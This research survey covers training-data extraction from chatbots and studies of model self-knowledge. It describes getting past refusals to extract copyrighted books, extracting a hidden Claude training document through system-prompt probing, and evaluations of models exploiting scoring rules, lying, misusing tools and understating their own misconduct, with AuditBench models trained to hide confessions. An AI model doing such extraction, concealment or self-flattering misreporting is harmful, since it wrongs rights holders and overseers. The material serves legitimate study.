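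To establish extraction, researchers compare the output with a known source and count only long matches. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The reason lies in how a model writes. The probability that it produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Suppose a model was not trained on a passage but gives each correct next token a probability of one half, which is a high estimate for ordinary prose. It would get 50 tokens in a row right about once in a million billion attempts. It would get a five-word phrase, which is about seven tokens, right about once in 128 attempts.

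Even a long match between a chatbot's output and a text doesn't show that the text was in its training data if the prompt also contained it. Cooper gives the example of a prompt that includes the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asks the chatbot to repeat it. A chatbot that does so is copying from the prompt.

### Books from four commercial chatbots

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output passages of its training text, using prompts unrelated to those passages. OpenAI's corpus was secret, so the researchers compared the output with a collection of text that developers had probably used for pretraining, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly more than 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

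In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 whole books from four chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, but the team first had to get past refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

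The team measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, almost exact passages and in the right order. A program finds every run of identical words, joins runs a word or two apart, and discards any still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words.

Suppose the book is a story of 1,000 words. The model reproduces 60 words exactly, changes one, reproduces another 70 exactly, and much later reproduces an isolated run of 30. The program joins the first two runs into a passage with 130 matching words and discards the run of 30. The recall is 130 out of 1,000, or 13 per cent, although 160 words matched. The measure therefore misses some real extraction, but it is very unlikely to count a coincidence.

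These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of near-verbatim text. When the team restarted from later chapters, it found that different starting points could produce different memorized passages, so the 4 per cent figure reflects the refusal more than how much the model had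 memorized.

*Harry Potter* is also an unusually favourable case. Most of the other experiments recovered 10 per cent or less, even though the team had mainly chosen books that an earlier study found Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 per cent of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. All four are famous and widely quoted on the web, so the procedure would probably recover much less of an ordinary novel. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* comes to about 3,700 words.

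None of the four companies had published its training data, so Ahmed and colleagues were claiming both that a model had memorized the text and that the text had been in its training data. As a control, they tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, well after all four models' training cutoffs. No model continued its opening closely enough for the team to go on to the second stage, as one would expect if the text recovered from the other books had come from training.

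But all four models failed in the same way on *The Duchess War*, which is in Books3, a book collection included in several common pretraining datasets. So failing to extract a book is weak evidence that a developer left it out of the training data.

Because a model's output depends partly on chance, one failed attempt to recover a passage is weak evidence that the model cannot reproduce it. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14 per cent chance of continuing it exactly. Counting continuations with small differences raised this to at least 36 per cent. The most probable continuation was one of the inexact ones, so a test that checked only that continuation for an exact match would have found nothing.

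The same team tested the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 2 on passages from Wikipedia and counted those that the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing. These made up 1.42 per cent of the passages when the team required an exact match and 2.57 per cent when it allowed small differences. The low rates fit the earlier finding that a model is far too small to store its corpus.

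The four chatbots in the book experiments date from the first half of 2025, and their successors may have memorized different text or refuse more consistently. Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025 and found three months later that the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports recovering up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book from fine-tuned versions of older models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. The fine-tuned models received plot summaries and expanded them into prose. In some experiments, the models were fine-tuned on one author's books and tested on books by others.

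Cooper argues that these percentages are invalid because they count matches of only five words and pool 100 attempts at every excerpt. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. On the generous assumption above, a model that had never seen a five-word phrase would have a 1 in 128 chance of producing it on each attempt, and a better than even chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts. The real odds are unknown and would vary by phrase.

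The plot summaries cause a second problem, because each is about half as long as the excerpt, keeps its order of events, and often contains exact phrases from it. The paper discounts five-word phrases that also occur in the prompt, but a detailed summary could still steer a model towards the original wording. Running the same test on a book that the models cannot have seen would show how much of the total is coincidence, but Cooper found no such control.

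Cooper co-wrote the study of the four chatbots and helped devise competing measures, so he is not a neutral critic. But readers can check his main objection themselves. He also accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose large amounts of memorized text. Even if it does, the result would apply to altered copies of the models, not to the chatbots the public uses.

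### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

Extracting a famous novel from a chatbot shows that the chatbot learned from it, but reveals little about how the developer shaped the chatbot's behaviour. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered text that reveals more about this. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes his account.

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Weiss was trying to get the model to output its system prompt, and several replies included a section labelled "soul_overview". He was used to Claude models inventing sections of their system prompts, but this one seemed unusually specific. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing remark in parentheses. He eventually recovered a text of about 14,000 tokens on Anthropic's mission and the character, values and conduct it wanted Claude to have. Gizmodo's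 *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that he described the find on the forum LessWrong.

Agreement between runs was a good reason to investigate but didn't prove that the document was real. When Yan and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash what model it was, it gave the same wrong name all ten times. A long text is much less likely than a short name to come out the same each time by accident, but it can happen. A model set to always choose the most probable next token will repeat an invented document as consistently as a memorized one.

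Even if the text was real, the model could have been reading it from a hidden part of its context. Weiss thought Anthropic had used it in training instead, but the text alone was not enough to show which explanation was right.

Willison had seen the text earlier but had not written about it because nobody had confirmed it. He published on 2 December, after Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document". She said Anthropic had trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning, in which a model learns from example text. The versions users had extracted were not always completely accurate, she said, but most were "pretty faithful". People at Anthropic had nicknamed the document the "soul doc", and she thought the model had picked up the name.

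On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to its preface, the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses. Weiss could not have learned about those uses from the text he recovered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the new approach as a move away from training Claude to follow a simple list.

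The constitution is a later version of the text Weiss recovered. Its acknowledgements credit Joe Carlsmith with leading the revision of "the fall 2025 draft". In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) puts the constitution at more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times the length of the recovered text.

The openings of the two texts show how closely they are related and how much Anthropic changed. The recovered text describes Anthropic's mission as developing AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable", while the published text refers to a safe transition through transformative AI. Both then call the company's strategy a calculated bet and justify it in the same 32 words, including a cross-reference to an earlier statement of its views. That match is just short of the usual minimum for extraction, but the parallels around it make coincidence very unlikely.

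No one can measure the accuracy of Weiss's text by comparing it with the constitution, because a difference could be either the model's mistake or Anthropic's revision. A reliable comparison would require the autumn draft. Outsiders still depend on Askell's statement to judge the accuracy of the recovered text as a whole. There is little reason to doubt her, because she was in a good position to know and was admitting to something Anthropic had not yet announced.

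### Reciting text without being able to report on it

When a model recites a memorized passage, each token makes the next one more probable. This explains how a chatbot can reproduce a novel without being able to say which novels it can reproduce. Someone has to supply a starting point. Ahmed and colleagues chose the books and typed in the opening sentences, and Weiss found the Claude document while looking for something else. A model's weights contain no list of everything it has memorized. If asked for one, the model would probably name famous books, only some of which it could recite.

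The output also doesn't show which text is memorized and which is invented. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with a scene in which Ser Waymar confronts the Others in the snow, as he does in the book. The names, the setting and much of the action were right, but near-verbatim recall of the book was zero. The team recovered most of a chapter of *Harry Potter* from the same model. A reader without copies of the two books could not tell which text was genuine, and asking GPT-4.1 would not help, since its answer would also be generated text.

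Recited text is better evidence about a chatbot's training than the chatbot's statements about it, because the recited text depends on the training data, as Šekrst's causation condition requires. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not have produced almost all of *1984* unless the text had been in its training data. The recitation is therefore strong evidence about training, but only for someone who compares it with the book.

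The recitation does not show where the developer got the text or whether it had the whole book. For example, GPT-4.1 could have learned the first chapter of *Harry Potter* from a free sample. Ahmed and colleagues claim that the complete book was in the training data only for the four books they recovered almost in full from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other books, they claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data.

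The Claude document has become harder to use as evidence. The recovered text has been online since late 2025, and Anthropic released the constitution under a licence that lets anyone copy it. Any company's model trained since then could have picked up either text from a web crawl. If a newer chatbot recites parts of the constitution, that no longer shows that its developer used the document to shape the chatbot's character.

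### Post-training examples from open-weight models

Weiss recovered a single document from post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for example dialogues from the same phase on a much larger scale. Chat software puts special markers around each turn of a conversation, and developers typically introduce those markers only in post-training. When the team gave a model only the markers that open a user's turn, the model wrote a plausible user request and then answered it.

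The team generated a million such texts with the 13-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 example dialogues that Ai2 had published. A separate model scored how similar the texts were in meaning, and the team counted a generated text as memorized if its closest match scored 0.95 or more.

One output was a multiple-choice question about the value of (12)³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. It matched a training example with a score of 0.986, although four of the five answer options were different. Comparing characters gave a score of only 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. But in both worked solutions, the exponents had turned into ordinary digits, so that 6⁴ appeared as 64, and this shared mistake is hard to explain except by copying. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted.

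Similarity of meaning is weaker evidence than a long exact match, however, because two people can independently write nearly the same algebra exercise. The team chose the 0.95 threshold by hand after looking at examples. In a smaller test of 1,000 outputs, the average score was 0.89, so a typical output did not count as memorized. With only the marker that begins any text, the average was 0.86, so the chat markers brought the output only slightly closer to the post-training data.

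Barbero and colleagues also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public mathematics problems. The model reproduced some of the questions word for word, even though this training rewards answers and does not directly teach a model to write questions. The probability of the model generating certain questions rose about a millionfold during reinforcement learning, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The team does not know why. The model may have memorized those questions or become more likely to write mathematics problems of that type in general.

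To find out how much of the original training the recovered text preserved, the team trained a smaller Olmo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted dialogues. It performed about as well on most tests as a model trained on Ai2's own dialogues, and slightly better on one set of school mathematics problems (78 per cent against 74). It scored lower on a test of following precise instructions (50 per cent against 66), probably because few of the extracted dialogues involved such instructions. The extracted text is a useful but uneven sample of the original dialogues. The experiment also suggests that a company that trains its chatbot on another chatbot's output acquires some of the original training data without seeing the dataset.

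The method does not work directly on closed chatbots, because the provider's software adds the markers and users can't control them. Users of open-weight models can control them, but often have no published training data to compare the results with. When Barbero and colleagues tried the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the model wrote a plausible question about an error in Python code, but they could say only that it resembled a training example. They could check the results from Olmo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, because the developers had released the post-training data.

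## Experiments that ask models what they learned

Researchers can check what a model says about itself if they already know the right answer. One way is to train the model on something they chose, such as a habit or a set of invented documents, and then ask about it. Another is to measure how the model behaves in many situations and ask it to predict the results. Both designs need a control, because a model could answer correctly from general knowledge about chatbots.

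### Predicting a single reply

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own replies. They showed a model a prompt and asked, for example, what the second character of its reply would be, whether a number in the reply would be even, or whether the model would choose the option that brought in more money. The model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The team then ran the prompt separately and compared the prediction with the actual reply.

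At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After the team fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

GPT-4o might have learned only patterns in its past replies, which an outside observer could learn too. As a control, the team trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. Training GPT-4o on more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour barely improved its predictions. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point when it predicted itself.

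After this training, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about GPT-4o's behaviour. On prompts where its replies had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new replies 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. Its predictions therefore depended at least partly on its current behaviour, as the causation condition requires.

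Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. For example, if asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first arrive at "Fuji" and then at "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer replies. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply.

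The models also had no special advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. The clearest evidence of self-knowledge therefore comes from questions with little practical use, such as what the second character of a reply will be, which anyone can find out by running the prompt.

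### Naming a newly trained habit

A more useful self-report would describe a habit that appears in many replies. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without describing it, and found that the models could sometimes name it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran versions of three of Betley and colleagues' experiments on open-weight models.

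Researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to take risks, for example by choosing a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. Every response they scored reported the habit correctly. They also trained Qwen2.5 Coder 32B to write code with security flaws, and 85 per cent of its responses reported that habit.

In the third experiment, Gemma 2 27B learned to steer the user into saying a certain word, either "ring" or "spring", without using that word in its own messages. When it was asked afterwards, in several ways, which word it wanted the user to say, its answers were consistent with the word it had been trained on in 66 per cent of cases for "ring" and 56 per cent for "spring".

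The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning. In the closest comparison, the team gave a model the internal change associated with a different habit, and only 10 to 22 per cent of responses counted as correct reports. Most of the effect on the questions about risk and code therefore probably came from the relevant training.

It took very little training to produce these reports. The team left the model's original weights fixed and trained a small add-on to one layer of the network. In simplified notation, the layer's output becomes:

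h = Wx + α(a·x)b

Here x is the layer's input, W its fixed weights and α a constant. Training adjusts only a and b, which are lists of numbers. Because a·x is a single number, the add-on can only move the output along one direction, b, by an amount that depends on x. The team found that adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's activations worked about as well. With the best such list, 87 per cent of the responses about code were correct reports.

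This suggests a simpler explanation than self-awareness. An internal push towards risk could make the model both choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the model examining any of its choices. The answer would still be evidence about the training, because the training created the push. But it would not show that the model can inspect its habits in general. The directions for risk and insecure code were also nearly unrelated, so the team found no sign of a shared mechanism for reporting habits.

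Asking the risk-trained model what AI agents in general prefer could test this explanation. If it also answered "risk" to that question, the training might have changed all its answers about risk, not only those about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues report no such control.

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to behave harmfully in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause emergent misalignment, and then on data known to reverse it. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful when misaligned than before the misalignment or after its reversal.

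Text about GPT-4.1 in the pretraining data can't explain the difference, because all the versions had the same pretraining. But a model that has begun to produce hostile text might call itself harmful just because that is more hostile text. The rating would be accurate and would depend on the training, as with the risky lotteries, but the model would not need to assess its own behaviour to produce it.

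### Recalling a complete set of documents

To answer the question "What were you trained on?", a model would have to name documents, which none of these models had to do. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can recall every training document on a given topic.

The researchers invented up to 64,000 diarists, gave each of them one to eight short entries, and fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents. The models then had to recall all of a named person's entries in order, and an answer with any error counted as wrong. For 90 per cent of the diarists, the training data also included this request and the correct answer, so that the models could learn the task. The researchers used some of the remaining diarists for the final test.

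With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million weights answered 91.9 per cent of the test questions correctly. A Pythia model with 70 million weights scored 21.6 per cent, and the smallest Flan-T5 model scored 13.1 per cent. The Flan-T5 score is close to the roughly 12.5 per cent expected of a model that had memorized every entry but guessed how many to recall, since equal numbers of diarists had one entry, two entries and so on up to eight. The researchers also found that models that were too small produced a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones learned when to stop.

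As a control, the team put all of a person's entries into one training document. Every model did better, and all the Flan-T5 models were almost perfect. The models could therefore memorize the text, but some had trouble combining pieces they had learned separately.

These results qualify the earlier point that a model's weights contain no list of what it has memorized. A model can learn to list the documents associated with a name it is given. But the diary entries were unusually easy to recall together, because every entry had the diarist's name and a number in its title, and the models trained on thousands of examples of the exact request. Web pages in a pretraining corpus have no such shared labels, and there may be far more than eight on a topic. The models were also small, with at most about 3 billion weights. Prato and colleagues did not test whether the repeated fine-tuning had damaged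 the models' general language ability.

### Matching behaviour to a description

A model might also identify itself by comparing its behaviour with something it read during training. To test this, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson invented three chatbots in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025). Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, but included no examples of how the chatbots talked.

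The researchers then showed the models a conversation in which the assistant's earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked for the assistant's name and behaviour. After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time. It also did so 49 per cent of the time when it saw no earlier replies, so part of this was a general preference for the name. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini did not reliably identify any of them. Models not trained on the descriptions could not supply the names.

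In a second experiment, the team trained the Axolotl habit into GPT-4o itself, through seven rounds of fine-tuning on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. Such words made up half of the replies after four rounds in the version that had trained on the descriptions, but only after all seven in the version that had not.

The first version also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but the rate peaked after the second round and had fallen below its starting level by the sixth. Its descriptions of the habit followed a similar pattern. The model could therefore keep the habit while becoming less likely to report it. Imran and colleagues suggest that the later rounds may have made it forget the earlier descriptions.

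This kind of matching could also cause mistakes. Many web pages describe how ChatGPT talks, so another company's chatbot that talks similarly might identify itself as ChatGPT. This could explain some of the wrong names that current models give, although the experiment covers only invented chatbots.

### Predicting everyday behaviour

The studies so far trained models before questioning them, but people who use a chatbot usually want to know about behaviour that wasn't trained into it for an experiment. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured such behaviour in nine evaluations and asked models to predict the results.

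The researchers tested twelve model configurations from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning switched on and off. Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to users, exploiting a faulty scoring rule, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and serious misconduct such as blackmail. In the other two, the model played an airline's customer-service agent, and the researchers recorded how often it broke the airline's rules and how often it transferred a customer to a human.

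In the evaluation on giving in to users, a model answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the user then insisted on a different option. The team recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. Separately, the team described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

The researchers scored the predictions by correlation. Suppose a model gives in on 10 per cent of history questions, 30 per cent of law questions and 50 per cent of chemistry questions. Predictions of 0, 10 and 20 per cent would score +1, the maximum, because they rise in step with the measured rates, even though two of them are much too low. A prediction of 0 per cent for every subject would score zero, because it doesn't distinguish between the subjects.

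As the main control, the team asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". A model that knows something specific about itself should predict its own behaviour better when the question is about itself. The team also checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour.

| Information in the question | Model's answer about itself | Model's answer about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
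|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the exact items helped, but asking a model about itself gave no detectable advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. With the exact items, the general question did 0.03 better, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 worse to 0.10 better.

The last column gives the other models an unfair advantage, because averaging several answers removes some of their random errors. Comparing individual models is more useful. With the exact items, a model's predictions correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. Most of the models' predictions about themselves were therefore about as accurate for other models.

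Seeing their own records did not give models an advantage either. When the researchers showed models their measured behaviour in other situations, the correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28.

The description before the general question addressed models as "you", so they might still have answered as if they were in the situation. Blandfort and Pawar therefore ran a preliminary test on the six smaller models with the descriptions rewritten in the third person. Questions about the model itself and about a generic assistant then produced correlations within 0.01 of each other.

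### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge in an evaluation where every model behaves alike. The researchers estimated how much of the reliably measured variation was specific to a model with this formula:

1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If r were 0.8 and c were 0.9, about 21 per cent of the variation would be specific to the model. The estimate was only about 4 per cent for factual knowledge, because the models largely did poorly on the same subjects. It was about 97 per cent for breaking the airline's rules.

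The two airline evaluations are therefore a better test of self-knowledge, and in both, the question about the model itself did better than the general question. With the exact items, it reached +0.11 for rule-breaking, against −0.09 for the general question. For handing customers over, the figures were +0.22 and +0.02.

This is weak evidence, however. Each model's correlation was based on only seven situations, and other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better, at +0.24 and +0.21. The models also saw only the opening of what could be a long exchange, so they may have failed because the rest was hard to predict.

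### The flattering bias

Models predicted less bad behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, their predictions were 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and 9 points lower with the exact items. In the knowledge evaluation, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

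A clearer description of the misconduct could make the denials stronger. In the evaluation with the faulty scoring rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would exploit the rule 75 per cent of the time. When it was told in the question that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction dropped to zero.

The evaluation on misusing tools shows why such denials are uninformative. When asked from a description alone, all twelve entries denied that they would use the forbidden tool. Three of them (GPT-5.5 in both settings and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on) never used it in the final test, but the other nine used it at an average rate of about 42 per cent.

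This example also shows a limit of the scoring method. A model that correctly predicts it will never do something earns no credit, because a correlation needs some variation in behaviour, so the researchers had to leave out several results from the best-behaved models. They also could not tell whether those models had recognized that they were being tested and behaved better as a result.

### Larger models

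Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that the larger models describe themselves more accurately than the smaller ones. On four evaluations based on short text exchanges, the correlation for the larger models' self-reports was 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. With the exact items, the average correlations were +0.36 for the larger models and +0.32 for the smaller ones.

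The interval includes a worthwhile improvement, so scale may still make a difference. Before scoring the final test, the researchers expected to rule out an improvement of more than 0.05, but they acknowledge that they could not. However, the larger models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the larger models' own behaviour, so any gains could come from a better general understanding of AI assistants.

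### Whether the studies conflict

The positive and negative results are compatible because the studies test different kinds of self-knowledge. A model can evidently become much better at predicting its single replies without becoming much better at describing its general behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four models and tested both abilities. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. For Qwen3 30B, accuracy rose from 34.2 to 70.2 per cent and the correlation from +0.13 to +0.20.

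Another result from their preliminary data helps explain the difference. Models read the questions from the knowledge evaluation and predicted how well another, named model would do. Their predictions fitted their own performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question probably sets off some of the processing that would answer it, and this affects the prediction whichever model it is about. This fits the idea that the models in *Looking Inward* worked out their reply internally. But a model could not use the same method to find how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, because no single reply contains that rate.

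The experiments on newly trained habits also test whether a model can report its overall tendency, while Blandfort and Pawar test whether it can report the situations in which it does something more often. A model trained to take risks that called itself risk-seeking in every situation would be right about its overall tendency but would score zero on Blandfort and Pawar's measure. Training in the habit experiments also made the model differ from an ordinary assistant in one specific respect, so a generic description of an assistant would have been wrong on that point, whereas it is at least partly right for most everyday behaviour.

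Fine-tuning on a single habit may also change a model in an unusually simple way. The habits in the experiments by Bozoukov and colleagues amounted to a push in one direction, whereas a commercial chatbot's tendency to give in to users could result from many kinds of training data with conflicting effects. If so, questioning a model might be more informative when a company has just adapted it for a narrow purpose than when it is a general-purpose chatbot. The studies don't test this directly, and the vowel habit shows that even a narrowly fine-tuned model may not keep reporting what it learned.

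### Describing a habit without knowing its cause

As in the earlier example of brief answers, a model that describes a habit correctly may have no information about its cause. One question for the risk-trained model stated that the model had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and asked which way. The question supplied the facts about training, so the model only had to add a word such as "risky".

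A model can also connect its behaviour to a training document that did not cause it. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl, a name it got from descriptions of an invented chatbot, but it learned to use words that begin with vowels mainly from the replies in the later fine-tuning. Someone who used the name to trace the vowel habit would have looked in the wrong dataset.

Only the diary experiment required models to reproduce their training documents. The successful models could list the entries that belonged to a person, but they did not have to say how any entry affected their behaviour. A model's report of a habit can still be useful, since a model that correctly says it writes insecure code gives its developer a reason to look for flawed programs in the training data.

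## Training a model to report what fine-tuning changed

Most of the models in these experiments had no practice describing their own habits. Researchers can provide that practice because, when they fine-tune a model to have a chosen habit, they already know the correct description of it. Since 2025, several teams have used such descriptions to train a small add-on to a model's weights. When they attach the add-on to a newly fine-tuned model, the model describes what the fine-tuning changed, sometimes correctly.

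### Diff interpretation tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* and called it diff interpretation tuning. Programmers use "diff" for the differences between two versions of a file. Here it means the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

The team starts with an ordinary chatbot, such as Qwen3 4B, and makes thousands of copies. It fine-tunes each copy to have a different habit and writes down the correct description. It then freezes the copies and trains a single add-on, attaching it to one copy after another, so that each copy gives its own description. The training minimizes this quantity:

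L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; M + Δᵢ + A)

M stands for the weights of the starting model, Δᵢ for the changes that gave copy i its habit, and A for the add-on. xᵢ is the question, yᵢ is the correct description, and n is the number of copies. p is the probability that copy i, with the add-on attached, answers the question with the correct description. M and Δᵢ stay fixed, so training can lower L only by changing A.

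One copy of Qwen3 8B, for example, learned to bring up the NBA, the American basketball league, whenever a message began with "Your SEP code is 432". When asked whether language models are smart, it compared them to star players if the message began with the code, and otherwise answered like any other chatbot. For this copy, xᵢ is "What topic have you been trained on?" and yᵢ is "the NBA". If the copy at first gives that answer a probability of 1 per cent, this example adds 4.6 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 90 per cent, it adds 0.1. The next copy gets the same question, but the correct answer might be "Harry Potter". The question and the add-on are the same for both copies, so only Δᵢ can account for a difference between their answers, and a report that changes with Δᵢ meets the causation condition.

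Goel and colleagues trained the add-on on 4,660 copies and tested it on another 100, each with a new topic. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Copies of Qwen3 4B averaged 4.76 with the add-on and 1.21 without it. When another model guessed the topic from the copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses averaged 1.38. None of these attempts used the secret code, so the add-on revealed a habit that would almost never show up in a normal conversation.

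But the add-on worked only for the kind of habit it was trained on. A second add-on, trained to describe copies fine-tuned on news stories, scored 4.22 on news and 1.22 on hidden topics, while the topic add-on scored 1.25 on news. Goel and colleagues also trained an add-on to report the secret code instead of the topic, but it failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They suggest that a model can easily set off its own habit but would have to work backwards to find the code, much as a program can check a password without storing it in readable form, though they call this explanation partly speculative.

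### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the same training objective but used a larger model and more varied habits. They trained their main add-on, which they call an introspection adapter, on about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B in six categories. Some copies always chose the cheapest home, others played down fire risks, and others added mistakes only when a user asked them to fix spelling.

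The team also added a second stage, using the same preference method that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. The adapter described copies that the team had held back from the first stage, and a judge model scored each description from 1 to 10. The team then trained the adapter to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower. It also paired correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated habits to discourage plausible inventions.

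The adapter probably uses information the copies already have. In tests on Qwen3 14B, adding one fixed list of numbers to one layer made correct reports 2.4 times as common. The list was the same for every copy, so it could not contain the answer for any one of them. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the result is introspection in the strict sense.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to have hidden habits. The 14 habits include flattery, invented citations and a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their habit from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The team then pressed the models to confess, rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the new versions. For half of the models,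 the training also penalized the original confessions.

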